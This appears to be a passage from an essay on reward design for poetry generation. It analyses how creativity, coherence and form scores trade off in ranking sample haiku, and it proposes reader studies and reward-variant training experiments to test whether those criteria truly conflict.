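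Changing the weight on creativity never makes the plain haiku rank first. The familiar haiku ranks first below about 0.63, the padded one between 0.63 and 0.86, and the obscure one above that. A developer who tried only different weights would see originality rise as consistency fell, and might conclude that the two cannot be combined.

Many English haiku don't follow the 5-7-5 pattern. If the user doesn't mind that, the form checker is wrong, and the plain haiku should score 1.0 for form. Its total then rises to 2.40, enough to win with equal weights. It leads the obscure haiku by only 0.05, so the developer should also correct the creativity judge.

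If the user insists on 5-7-5, the plain haiku breaks the rule, and RLMR would always make it less likely. But a haiku can follow the rule without padding. "Snow crosses the sea / on the ferry, empty chairs / all facing the shore" has the right number of syllables and keeps the image. Form and creativity conflict here only if the generator never finds a version like this. The padded haiku is probably easier to find, because it only adds two words to the plain one.

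### What would settle the question

No published study appears to train on all five criteria. DivLM comes fairly close, since its reward covers following the prompt, coherence, length and variety. The fiction used in its first stage had toxic text removed, but the reward does not include toxicity.

Before training a generator, researchers could test whether these criteria conflict by collecting 1,000 poems from a base model and asking readers which are original, coherent and correct in form. If 5 poems met all three criteria, a generator could in principle write only such poems at a KL divergence of $-\ln(0.005)$, or 5.3 nats, from the base model. The criteria would then be compatible, even if ordinary training failed to combine them. If readers found none, such poems would probably make up less than 0.3% of the model's output, but they could still be possible.

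The second test would train copies of one model, each on one of four rewards. The first reward would cover only coherence and form, and the other three would add originality for each poem, variety within the group of poems, or both. The researchers would run this training on both a base model and an instruction-trained one, to see whether the starting point had already limited the range of poems. Half the requests should be for strict forms and half for free verse.

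Readers would rate originality and coherence separately, without knowing which model wrote each poem, and would also rate the variety within sets of 16 poems written for the same request. Some should be experienced poetry readers, who may be better at telling an original image from an obscure one. Researchers would then compare versions with equal coherence and equally correct form. If the rewards for originality and variety raise those ratings without reducing coherence or correctness of form, the earlier rewards were the problem. If coherence falls whenever originality rises, even when readers confirm that the scorers are accurate, the conflict is more likely to be real. A conflict that appears only in the strict forms would suggest that form is the cause.
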